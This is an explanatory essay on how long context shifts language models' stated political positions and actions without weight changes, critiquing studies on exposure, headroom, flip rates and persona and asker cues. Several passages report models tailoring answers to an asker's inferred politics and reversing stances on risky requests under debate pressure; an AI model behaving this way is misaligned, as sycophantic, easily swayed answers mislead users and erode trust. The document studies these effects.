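# Why the direction of content changes how language models drift under long exposure

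## How a model's answers can change while its weights stay fixed

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The weights then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, but the model's answers can still change. If a model processes a long document or conversation before it gets a political or moral question, it may answer differently than it would have without that earlier text. Drift is a change in a model's answers or actions caused by what has built up in its context, with its weights unchanged. Exposure is the amount of text, or the number of turns, that comes before the test, and direction is the side of the question that the text favours.

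### Context and weights

The context is all the text a model can draw on while it produces an answer: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and any documents that a person or a search tool has added. The context window is the upper limit on that text, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The *Glossary* published by the AI company Anthropic likens the window to a "working memory", as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. Windows have grown much larger. GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had room for 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages. Anthropic's flagship models now hold up to a million tokens, which the company's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

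The window also fills up without anybody planning it. In a chat, every message and reply stays in the window and goes back through the model at the next turn, as Anthropic explains in its developer guide *Context windows*. When space runs short, an application may replace the conversation with a summary written by the model. Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them at the start of the next, so a new chat does not always start with an empty context.

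The main finding about GPT-3 was that text in the context window can change what a model does without changing its weights. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. When they put a few worked examples of a task into the context, such as English phrases with their French translations, the model did the task better than it did without them. More examples generally helped more.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, combines two kinds of layer. An attention layer gathers information from the tokens in the context into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A feed-forward layer then multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights, W, and processes the result. A(x) is the vector that attention produces when a question x stands alone, and A(C, x) is the vector it produces when a context C, such as a book, comes before the question. W is the same in both cases,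 but the answer can differ because W multiplies a different vector.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked which edit to W would have had the same effect as the book. For a simplified block with one layer of each kind, the smallest such edit is

ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by A(x) gives exactly W A(C, x), the result with the book in the context. The edit ΔW is mathematically equivalent to the context's effect, but the computer never actually changes the weights, and the effect ends when the context is removed. The edit also depends on x, so the same book amounts to a slightly different edit for each question. Adding a page that doesn't change the attention vector leaves the edit unchanged. The formula helps explain why a book in the context window can act like a little extra training, but it doesn't predict which way a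 particular book will push an answer, or for how long.

### Stated belief and behaviour

An evaluator can't observe what a model believes, so measuring drift requires observable substitutes. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two. One is stated belief, the answer y that a model gives to a question x about its position, such as whether it supports gun control. Because a model picks its words partly at random, its answer to the same question can vary, so the evaluator estimates a probability, p(y | x, ∅), where ∅ is an empty context. After the model has processed some context c, the evaluator asks again and estimates p(y | x, c). Drift in stated belief is the difference between the two probabilities.

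Changes in behaviour are measured like changes in answers, by comparing p(a | x, ∅) before with p(a | x, c) after, where a is an action the model chooses from the available ones. A model may say it supports veganism, but whether it picks the vegan restaurant when asked to arrange a dinner has to be observed separately. Geng and colleagues gave the models simulated tools for such tasks and had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge which position each action reflected. They note that neither the answers nor the actions need match an inner belief, just as people sometimes give survey answers that sound respectable. The term "stated belief" therefore implies nothing about an inner state.

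The baseline is the model's answers before any exposure, and a single run measures it badly. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) put each policy statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. That may be more than most evaluators can collect, but it gives an idea of how much repetition a reliable baseline can require.

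### Where a baseline comes from

With no context beyond the question, a model's choice between "support" and "oppose" can depend only on the question and the weights, which come from training. A training default is a leaning or habit that a model shows when the context does not prompt a different one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, uses "defaults" for intended behaviours that users or developers can override. Training defaults also include behaviours that nobody intended. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They asked a version of Olmo 3, a model with openly published training data, to choose a random popular butterfly, and it answered "Monarch" in all 30 samples. It still did so 93% of the time when the request was reworded as an everyday task, such as choosing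 a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Its most common random number, 42, was much more fragile, falling from 73% of answers to 13% when the request was reworded in the same way.

Such a default could arise at any of several stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. A political leaning could enter at this stage because some views are more common in the text than others. In a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, Ceron and colleagues classified 3.84% of documents as left-leaning, 2.17% as right-leaning, and the rest as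 neutral.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, still by predicting the next token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labellers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The model learns the manner of an assistant at this stage, and it could also learn anything else the example responses have in common, such as a habit of hedging, a reluctance to take sides, or an opinion.

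Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on human judgements instead of examples to imitate. People compare several responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model to raise the predicted reward of its responses. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, so leanings that the raters never had occasion to reward or punish may well survive. Ouyang and colleagues, who hired 40 contractors, acknowledged that the procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly those labellers and the researchers themselves. A developer can also choose a trait and reward it directly, as Anthropic has done since early 2024 with traits that bear on political even-handedness.

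Actual training recipes have more stages than this. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents two more rounds of training between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Lambert describes recent models that go through many cycles of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers also disagree about which stage matters most. Ceron and colleagues find that most base models already take the political stances common in their training data, whereas *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to the stages after pretraining. The two studies cover different subjects, so both may be right.

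### Baseline, headroom and saturation in one example

Suppose an evaluator asks a model many times, each time in a fresh context, whether a city should have rent control. The model supports it in 80% of its answers, which is the baseline. The evaluator then repeats the test with part of a book against rent control in the context, and separately with part of a book in favour. The figures below are invented.

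| Exposure | Support after the book against rent control | Support after the book for rent control |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 80% | 80% |
| 5,000 tokens | 74% | 88% |
| 20,000 tokens | 63% | 88% |
| 80,000 tokens | 48% | 88% |

The book in favour of rent control is congruent content because it agrees with most of the model's baseline answers, and the book against it is incongruent. Headroom is how far the answers can move in a given direction before they reach the end of the scale. This model has 20 percentage points of headroom toward support and 80 toward opposition, so the largest possible shift is four times as big for the book against rent control.

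A plot of drift against exposure is an exposure curve. For the book against, the curve climbs from 6 points to 17 to 32 and is still climbing at the longest length. For the book in favour it reaches 8 points by 5,000 tokens and then lies flat. The point after which more exposure produces no further drift is saturation, and in this example it arrives while 12 points of headroom remain. Saturation is therefore something other than running out of scale, though a model that does hit the end of the scale will look saturated as well. (Whether a step from 80% to 88% is really smaller than one from 50% to 62% depends on the scale, and on the log-odds scale it is not.)

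*AMEL* (2026) uses the same design to study how earlier verdicts in a conversation bias a model's next one. It compares a model's verdict on an item without any history with its verdict on the same item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns. Nine in ten of the earlier verdicts are "yes" in one condition and "no" in another. A third condition has an even split, so that an effect of length isn't mistaken for an effect of direction. The exposure curve was flat, so any drift was already present after 5 turns.

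### Flip rate and net shift

Evaluators usually ask a model many questions, so they have to decide how to combine the changes in its answers. The flip rate is the share of answers that change, in any direction. The net shift is the movement in one direction minus the movement in the other. The two measures can differ widely on the same data because opposite changes cancel out in the net shift but all count toward the flip rate.

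A model might give seven progressive answers and three conservative ones to ten yes-or-no questions. After it reads some text, three of the progressive answers become conservative and all three conservative answers become progressive. The flip rate is 60%, because six of the ten answers changed, but the net shift is zero, because the model still gives seven progressive answers and three conservative ones. If three answers had moved right and none left, the flip rate would be only 30%, but the net shift would be 30 percentage points toward the conservative side. The net shift is therefore the number needed to tell whether a text pulled the model in the text's own direction.

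A flip rate can be high even without drift. A model that supports rent control in 80% of its answers has a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of contradicting itself when asked twice with nothing in between. These chance flips go in both directions, so on average they cancel out in the net shift, but they all count toward the flip rate.

In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated beliefs after reading. Its net shift was only 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and 1.4 after progressive ones, toward the text's side in both cases, so much of the change must have cancelled out.

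When Geng and colleagues varied how much text a model read, drift kept growing with conservative texts, but with progressive texts it came early and then stopped. Why would the direction of the content make this difference?

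## The reading experiment that found a difference by direction

In November 2025, Geng and colleagues published four tests of whether a model's opinions stay the same while it works. In two of them, another model argues with the model under test. In the other two, the model reads a political text or searches the web for material about one, without anyone trying to persuade it. The difference between conservative and progressive content comes from the reading test, and the result about length is based on only four books.

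The arguments produced the largest changes. GPT-5 reversed 54.7% of its stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and risky requests after debating another model, and 72.7% when the researchers told the other model to rely on facts and data. In the persuasion tests, most of the movement in stated beliefs came in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversations grew longer. These conversations had no left or right side, so drift that comes early and then stops is not unique to progressive content. It may be as important to explain why the conservative books kept shifting the model as why the progressive ones stopped.

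### What the models read and how they answered

The reading test asks the model to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement on each of 51 political topics. Some topics, such as gun control, abortion and the death penalty, divide the American left from the right fairly cleanly, but others, such as nuclear power and building more housing, do not. Legal cannabis appears on the list twice under different names.

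After collecting the baseline answers, the researchers gave the model one of 14 texts, seven conservative-leaning and seven progressive-leaning. They cut each text off at 80,000 words if it ran longer. The conservative group includes Machiavelli's *The Prince* and a work by Edmund Burke. The progressive group includes John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, a long speech by Senator Bernie Sanders and a paper on wealth taxes. Then the model answered the 51 questions again.

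The reading was not entirely passive, because the model had to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document". When it answered the questions again, its context therefore presumably held its own summary as well as the book. A summary of a manifesto repeats its demands, but a work of social theory may have none to repeat.

In the action test, the model had simulated tools and a job. In the immigration scenario, it worked at a border checkpoint, where it could inspect each application and had to approve or deny entry. One model turned away a French business traveller whose documents were missing. The judging model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although a border officer of any politics might have done the same.

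The table gives the share of conservative answers at baseline, followed by the flip rates for stated beliefs and for actions.

| Model | Conservative at baseline | Beliefs, after reading | Beliefs, after web research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.6% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4% | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
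| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 41.3% | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.5% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.6% | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

People usually quote the 27.2% figure for Grok 4, which is an average over all 14 texts, both conservative and progressive. In their abstract, however, Geng and colleagues attribute it to reading texts "from the opposing position".

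Web research changed fewer stated beliefs in every model, though the number fell by more than half only for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The paper's explanation is that research agents, for copyright reasons, tend to keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents, which would fit an effect of exposure. But the two tests differ in more than length, because an agent researching a book also chooses its own sources, and much of what it finds will be writing about the book, perhaps by critics.

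The web research results also give a rough upper limit on how many flips are due to chance. GPT-5 flipped only 1.7% of its stated beliefs after research, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13.5% it flipped after reading. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, the two rates differ by only two to four percentage points, so most of their flips after reading could be due to chance. Most models changed their actions about as often after research as after reading, and Grok 4 changed slightly more of its actions after research.

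GPT-5's own figure is inconsistent, though. In the second version of the paper, it is 13.5% in the main table, an average of 10.4% in the book-by-book results, and 5.3% in the significance tests, which cover 39 questions instead of 51. All three are above 1.7%, so GPT-5 probably did respond to the books, but the exact size of its response is uncertain. The lower figures would also leave less room for opposite changes that cancelled out.

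### Net movement toward each side

Geng and colleagues conclude that conservative reading moved the models further than progressive reading did. GPT-5 fits that conclusion well, with a net shift of 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and 1.4 after progressive ones, but at least half the models do not. Claude Sonnet 4 had a net shift of 4.5 points after each kind of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted more after the progressive texts (8.6 points) than after the conservative ones (5.1), and so did GPT-OSS-120B (3.9 against 0.6).

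Even where the divide appears, it is hard to interpret because the experiment included no neutral text. A long cookbook or a history of railways might also have moved the answers. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) included this control in *Reading Too Much into Context*. They gave five models real Reddit posts that took a side on housing, energy or working from home, and also neutral passages on the same subjects. The neutral passage about work raised the models' preference for remote work by 7.87 points on average, the largest such shift among the three subjects. Measured against the neutral passage instead of an empty context, the posts in favour of remote work looked weaker and the posts in favour of the office looked stronger, though the confidence intervals (the ranges of effects compatible with the data) for both include zero. The distance between the two sides stayed the same.

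The same arithmetic could apply to GPT-5. Suppose any long book, whatever its politics, moves the model's answers c points toward the conservative side, and a partisan book also moves them d points toward its own side. Then c + d = 7.2 after conservative reading and d − c = 1.4 after progressive reading, so d = 4.3 and c = 2.9. On these assumptions, the two kinds of book are equally persuasive, and the whole imbalance comes from the effect of reading any long book.

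A neutral push of 2.9 points is plausible, because a small increase in randomness could produce it. GPT-5 starts with 21.6% conservative answers, so anything that makes its answers more random will on average move them closer to an even split, which for this model means further right. If a long context turned one answer in ten into a coin toss, the conservative share would rise by 0.1 × (50 − 21.6), or about 2.8 points. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the experiment can't rule it out.

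There is evidence that context can disturb a model's answers whether it supports or contradicts them. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) put a single statement before a question and measured how it affected the answer the model would otherwise have given. On factual questions, a false statement cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements also lowered accuracy in every model, and accuracy fell even when the added text was the model's own earlier answer. Direction still mattered, because statements that contradicted the natural answer lowered accuracy the most. An unsigned flip rate would combine this effect of direction with the disturbance that occurs regardless of direction.

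### Four books at three lengths

To test the effect of length, Geng and colleagues chose four of the texts and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of each. The two conservative texts were *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, the Heritage Foundation think tank's programme for the next Republican president, and *The Conservative Mind*, Russell Kirk's admiring history of conservative thought. The two progressive texts were *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of the rise and decline of public debate in Europe, and *Development as Freedom*, the economist Amartya Sen's argument for judging economic development by the freedoms people gain from it.

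With the conservative texts, longer reading generally changed more answers, and the flip rate was still rising at 80,000 tokens. With the progressive texts, answers typically changed early, and a model whose answers had not changed by then generally kept them through the much longer text. The qualifiers "generally" and "typically" come from the paper, so these are tendencies across a handful of curves, with exceptions.

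The experiment used these four texts because they had already produced observable changes. That is a reasonable way to find changes to plot, but it leaves out less effective books. A book can also look powerful in one run partly by luck. If the run that led to its selection also supplied the last point on its curve, the curve will tend to rise at the end because of how the book was chosen. This could happen to books from either side, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but with only two books per side, a little luck could noticeably affect the comparison. One changed answer out of 51 moves a book's flip rate by about two points.

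It is also hard to judge the shape of the curves from only three lengths. Each length is four times the one before, so the step from 5,000 to 20,000 tokens adds 15,000 tokens, while the step from 20,000 to 80,000 adds 60,000. If both steps changed the same number of answers, each token in the longer step would have had a quarter of the effect. So a curve that "continues to rise" on such a plot may still be flattening. The curves plot flip rates, which don't show whether the later changes went toward the book's position. A flat line could mean that a progressive text had stopped changing answers, or that it was still moving some left while moving others back.

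### Differences between the books

The four books differ in far more than their politics. *Mandate for Leadership* goes through the federal government department by department and recommends what to do with each. Habermas writes about newspapers, coffee houses and the idea of a public. Many of the 51 questions concern things a government could do next year, and a policy manual is much more obviously relevant to them than Habermas's book is.

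This alone could produce the two curves. A longer excerpt from a policy manual is likely to cover more policies, so it can be relevant to more of the questions. A theoretical book may convey its general outlook in the opening pages and then discuss matters unrelated to the questions, in which case a longer excerpt would add nothing relevant. With a progressive policy manual and a conservative work of theory, the progressive curve would then be the one that kept rising.

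*The Conservative Mind* is a history of ideas, not a manual, so if its curve rose as steadily as the other conservative book's, policy detail can't be the whole explanation. But Kirk does name conservatism in his title and spends hundreds of pages commending it, while *Development as Freedom* makes a case for markets as well as public services. A model summarising Kirk's book has to describe conservatism, but it could summarise Sen's without using the word "progressive".

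The full set of 14 texts gives the rival explanation more support. Across them, Grok 4's flip rate averaged 26.6%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20.3 points. GPT-5's averaged 5.3%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Since a flip rate can't fall below zero, a few texts must have accounted for most of GPT-5's flips. *The Prince* and the Burke text moved the models little more than the progressive texts did. Texts on the same side also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 26.3% of its actions after web research on *Development as Freedom*, but only 2.6% after research on the wealth-tax paper. With this much variation within each side, two books are too few to represent a direction.

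Matched texts would remove the problem, and Zheng and colleagues used a version of them in an experiment outside politics. For each of 24 everyday workplace decisions, they wrote one report about things going well and one about things going badly. Averaged over eight models, the bad reports moved choices 24.6 points toward caution and the good ones moved them 25.3 points away from it. Individual models responded less evenly. GPT-5.6 Sol started almost exactly in the middle, then moved 49.9 points toward caution after bad reports and only 17.0 points away from it after good ones. So differences between texts may account for much of a lopsided result, but some models also respond unequally to matched texts.

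### Removing the relevant sentences

If the books worked by supplying arguments about particular policies, removing those arguments should weaken the effect. Geng and colleagues tested this on two models, using three conservative texts, three progressive texts and ten survey topics. They ranked every sentence by its closeness to the survey topic, using an embedding model, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. They then either masked the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences or gave the model only those sentences. The table shows the flip rates.

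| What the model read | Grok 4, conservative | Grok 4, progressive | DeepSeek-V3.1, conservative | DeepSeek-V3.1, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 90.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 10 closest sentences masked | 86.7% | 73.3% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| 50 masked | 83.3% | 76.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 100 masked | 90.0% | 83.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 200 masked | 90.0% | 53.4% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
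| Only the 10 closest | 76.7% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Only the 200 closest | 90.0% | 73.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Masking had no consistent effect. Grok 4 changed as many answers after reading the conservative texts with 200 sentences masked as it did after reading them in full. With masking, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed fewer answers after the conservative texts and more after the progressive ones. But each percentage is based on only 30 answers, from three texts and ten topics, so the fall from 16.7% to 6.7% after the conservative texts is a difference of three answers. The authors conclude that the shift comes from the "broader contextual framing" that builds up over the whole text, and that specific information about a topic is not the main cause.

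That may be right, but the test doesn't establish it. At 20 words to a sentence, an 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 leaves roughly 95% of it untouched. An argument about welfare can run through a chapter without any one sentence resembling the phrase "expanding welfare programs", and the authors warn that their method detects similarity of meaning better than relevance. The other half of the test is evidence against accumulated framing, at least for Grok 4. Ten sentences on their own changed 76.7% of its answers in the conservative condition and 63.3% in the progressive one, which is most of the effect of the full texts. With 200 sentences, the effect matched or exceeded that of the full texts.

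Grok 4's flip rates are also too high for all the flips to be drift toward the books. A text can only convert answers that started on the opposite side, so if the ten topics and the baseline answers were the same for the conservative and progressive texts, the two conversion rates can add up to at most 100%. Grok 4's flip rates add up to 160%, so at least 60 points must come from answers that moved away from the text's side. The effect that remained after masking was therefore partly a general instability in the answers. A test of the framing explanation would have to count only movement toward the book.

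Other work still gives reason to suspect framing. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) took questions from British, American and Australian election surveys and rewrote them with politically loaded words or partisan assumptions, which changed the positions models stated. However, that framing was in the question itself, so a model could hardly answer without responding to it, whereas a book's framing may be tens of thousands of tokens before the question.

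The wind-energy test by Zheng and colleagues is closer to the masked book, since the added text contained nothing relevant. The models read accounts of everyday activities and then judged claims about wind power. All five models became more willing to accept false claims, by 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. Their acceptance of true claims hardly increased, but it was already about 89%, which left less room for a rise. A text can evidently change an answer without supplying any relevant information. But the accounts also took no side on wind power, so the result fits general disturbance at least as well as framing.

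### Claims about direction and significance

In the study, Grok 4 only read the texts, and its weights did not change. But when the first author, Jiayi Geng, described the study for a wider audience in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the article opened with Grok 4 "being trained on a dataset of 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy" and attributed the changed answers to the change in training data. The same article later states, though, that belief drift can occur without any update to the model's parameters.

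Geng and colleagues also claim more about direction than their statistics support. They write that p-values below 0.05 suggest systematic shifts in consistent directions. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, so its meaning depends on how the test defines "no effect". They tested whether each model's average flip rate was above zero. Chance flips alone would put it above zero, so a model could pass this test without drifting. Their other test compared how often the four closed models changed their answers, and the rates were very different (p = 2.33 × 10⁻²⁵). This is convincing evidence that Grok 4 is less stable than GPT-5, but it doesn't show whether either model's answers shift toward the book's politics.

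### The authors' explanation

All six models gave mostly progressive answers at baseline, so they had more room to move right than left. Geng and colleagues say this likely explains why conservative texts produced the larger net shift. They don't explain the shape of the curves, and they say the underlying mechanism remains unclear. Lack of room would most simply explain an early stop if the models had no conservative answers left to change. But GPT-5's net shift was 1.4 points from a baseline of 21.6%, so about a fifth of its answers were still conservative after the progressive texts.

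## Room to move: how the starting position shapes the size of a shift

Geng and colleagues attribute the larger conservative shift to headroom. The models gave mostly progressive answers, so they had more room to move right. But headroom only limits how far a model can move, so explaining how far it does move requires a second assumption. The simplest is that conservative and progressive texts change the same fraction of the answers that oppose them. Suppose that fraction is a tenth, and 80% of a model's answers are progressive and the rest are conservative. A conservative book then moves the model 8 points right, and a progressive book moves it 2 points left. The conservative shift is four times as large, even though the books are equally persuasive, because the conservative book has four times as many opposing answers to change.

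Under this rule, GPT-5, which began with 21.6% conservative answers, should have moved 3.6 times as far after conservative books as after progressive ones. The actual ratio was about 5, which is close for such small shifts. Claude Sonnet 4 should have moved about twice as far right as left, but it moved equally far in both directions. Studies that use short prompts instead of books have much more data, so they test the rule better.

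### Where current models start

This account depends on models starting left of centre, and audits have repeatedly found that they do. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, April 2026) gave six models three questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three. One was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis and a social one. Another consisted of 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, which also supplied the answers of Americans who lean Democrat or Republican. Each model was closer to the Democrats on 57–63% of these questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. A model's room to move left therefore depends on the questionnaire as well as the model, and is smaller when the questions are more partisan.

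*PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play roles in political scenarios over several turns and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero wasn't statistically significant. Even the most liberal model was about 60 points below the top of the scale.

A score near the centre is harder to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 300 versions that varied the language, wording and answer format. The larger models leaned left and libertarian. The smallest landed near the centre, but exactly half its answers fell on each side, as would be expected if it had picked them at random. The split stayed the same when the model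 was told to play a Marxist or a free-marketeer. Its score left room to move in every direction, but none of the personas in the multiple-choice test shifted it.

### Distance travelled and distance remaining

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of headroom in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. They wrote 12 political personas of 70 to 250 words: economically left, economically right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian, each at three strengths. They put each persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered 70 statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers.

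The answers place a model on a map with an economic axis, e, and a society axis, s. Both run from 0 to 100, with 100 at the left or progressive end and 0 at the right or traditional end. Displacement is how far the model moved from its baseline. If it started at (e₀, s₀) and ended at (e₁, s₁), the displacement is

d = √[(e₁ − e₀)² + (s₁ − s₀)²]

Proximity is the model's remaining distance from the end of the axis the persona pointed to, so a lower figure means the model came closer. For a left-wing persona that distance is 100 − e₁, and for a right-wing one it is e₁. The table gives the averages for the strongest version of each persona.

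| Persona | Displacement | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

On the economic axis, the models moved further under the right-wing persona but came closer to the target under the left-wing one. An auditor's conclusion about which direction the models yield to more easily would therefore depend on whether the auditor looked at displacement or at the distance remaining. Bućan and colleagues explain the difference by the models' starting positions. Six of the seven models started on the left of the economic axis and all seven started on the progressive side of the society axis, so a right-wing persona had to move them further.

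Their averages fit the proportional rule surprisingly well. On the economic axis, the left-wing persona moved the average model to 92.15 and the right-wing persona moved it to 11.48. Movement along that axis can't exceed the total displacement, so the average baseline must lie between about 54 and 63. Anywhere in that range, the models moved through 78% to 83% of the available room in each direction. Headroom therefore accounts for almost all of the imbalance on economics.

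Starting position explains less on social questions. The authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one and also left them closer to its target, so the ranking doesn't reverse when measured by distance to the target. This is partly because the society axis measures tradition against progress, which doesn't quite match these personas. The questionnaire's government axis, which runs from authority to liberty, fits them better. On that axis, the average model started at about 56, fell to about 6 under the authoritarian persona and rose by 29 points under the libertarian one. It moved 89% of the available distance toward authority and 67% of the available distance toward liberty. Bućan and colleagues describe this as a difference in magnitude and not in compliance, since every persona moved the models in the intended direction. But the different starting distances explain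 only some of the difference in magnitude. Each persona had only one wording, so the authoritarian text may simply have been more strongly written.

Unlike the book experiment, this experiment included a control, a politically neutral persona of 228 words. This persona moved DeepSeek V3.1 by 3.94 points, compared with an average of 37.78 for the four extreme personas, so adding text of this length has little effect by itself.

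Neutral answers complicate the idea of headroom. The questionnaire allowed them, and without a persona the models gave them 38% of the time. The rate was 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. A model that mostly answers "neutral" sits near the middle of the map, but a persona can move it just by making it take sides, without reversing any opposing answers. Geng and colleagues allowed only two answers to each question, so this kind of movement couldn't appear in the stated beliefs they measured.

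### Stronger prompts that moved models less

The models had the least room to move left on the economic axis, and there a stronger persona sometimes shifted them less than a milder one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5 and Grok 4.3 all had a smaller total displacement under the revolutionary left-wing persona than under the one a step below it. On the economic axis alone, five of the seven models shifted less under the revolutionary persona. The other two were Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, whose total displacement still grew because they kept moving on the society axis.

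A model that is running out of room should shift less and less with stronger prompts, but it shouldn't go backwards. The models hadn't retreated into neutrality either, since they gave neutral answers only 1.9% of the time under this persona. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may resist extreme positions, or that the models may have reached the limit of what their training allows. They also leave open the possibility that the questionnaire is at fault, which probably merits checking first. A revolutionary who regards all private wealth as theft could well reject a modest reform that a social democrat would support, and the scoring would count that rejection as a move to the right.

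The retreat is also different from the plateau in the reading experiment. The three strengths are three different texts with increasingly radical content, whereas the reading experiment gave the models increasingly long excerpts of one text.

### Conservative and progressive askers

Törnberg and Schimmel changed the prompt much less than a persona does. They added a single sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and kept the question and answer options the same. They collected 30,990 responses across the whole study.

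On the 500 Pew questions with the largest partisan gaps, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of questions when the asker was unnamed. This share rose to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the asker was a conservative Republican. The conservative shift was 8.0 times as large as the progressive one in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution of answers would have to move, and how far, to turn it into another. The models moved 0.081 toward Republicans under the conservative cue and 0.010 toward Democrats under the progressive cue.

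The direction of this result is reliable because all six models show it, but the ratio of 8.0 is not. When the researchers averaged four runs instead of using one, the mean shift toward Democrats fell from 0.010 to roughly zero, while the effect of the conservative cue hardly changed. The ratio divides by the shift toward Democrats, so it can take almost any value when that shift is so close to zero. The researchers' statistical model, which measures both shifts by the distance to Democrats, gives a ratio of about 13.

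The measure itself also limits how large a shift can appear. Suppose 80% of Democrats choose option A and 20% choose option B. A model that answers A is at a distance of 0.2 from them, the closest any single answer can get. If the model already answers A when the asker is unnamed, the measure can't show a progressive cue moving it closer to Democrats on that question.

Shifts in the share of questions are easier to compare relative to the room the models had to move. At baseline, they had 23–30 points of room on the left and 70–77 on the right. They moved 10–17 points left and 28–62 points right. Using the midpoint of each range, they moved through about half the room on the left and three-fifths on the right. Most of the imbalance disappears when the shifts are measured this way.

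### What the correlations can show

If the size of a shift depends on how much room a model has to move, models that start further left should move further right under a conservative cue and less far left under a progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel found this pattern. Baseline lean correlated with the shift at +0.80 under the conservative cue and −0.79 under the progressive cue. They note that limits at both ends of the scale would produce this pattern. They also take it as a sign that the models accommodate the asker, because they argue that a model with a firm left-wing ideology ought to resist a conservative cue more, not less.

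A correlation between a starting point and the change from it is hard to interpret, however, because the starting point is part of both quantities. If you roll a die twice and record how far the second roll falls below the first, high first rolls will tend to come with large falls, even though the rolls are unrelated. The same happens if the baseline lean B and the lean after the cue F are unrelated and have the same variance σ². The shift B − F then has variance 2σ² and covariance σ² with B, so its correlation with B is σ²/(σ × σ√2) = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Measuring the shift as F − B gives −0.71.

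The two reported correlations are only a little stronger than that. The comparison isn't exact, because the artefact weakens when F varies much more than B, as it does for the conservative cue, where the models' shares ranged over 29 points after the cue and only 7 before it. For the progressive cue the two ranges are similar, so chance alignment of this kind could account for most of the −0.79.

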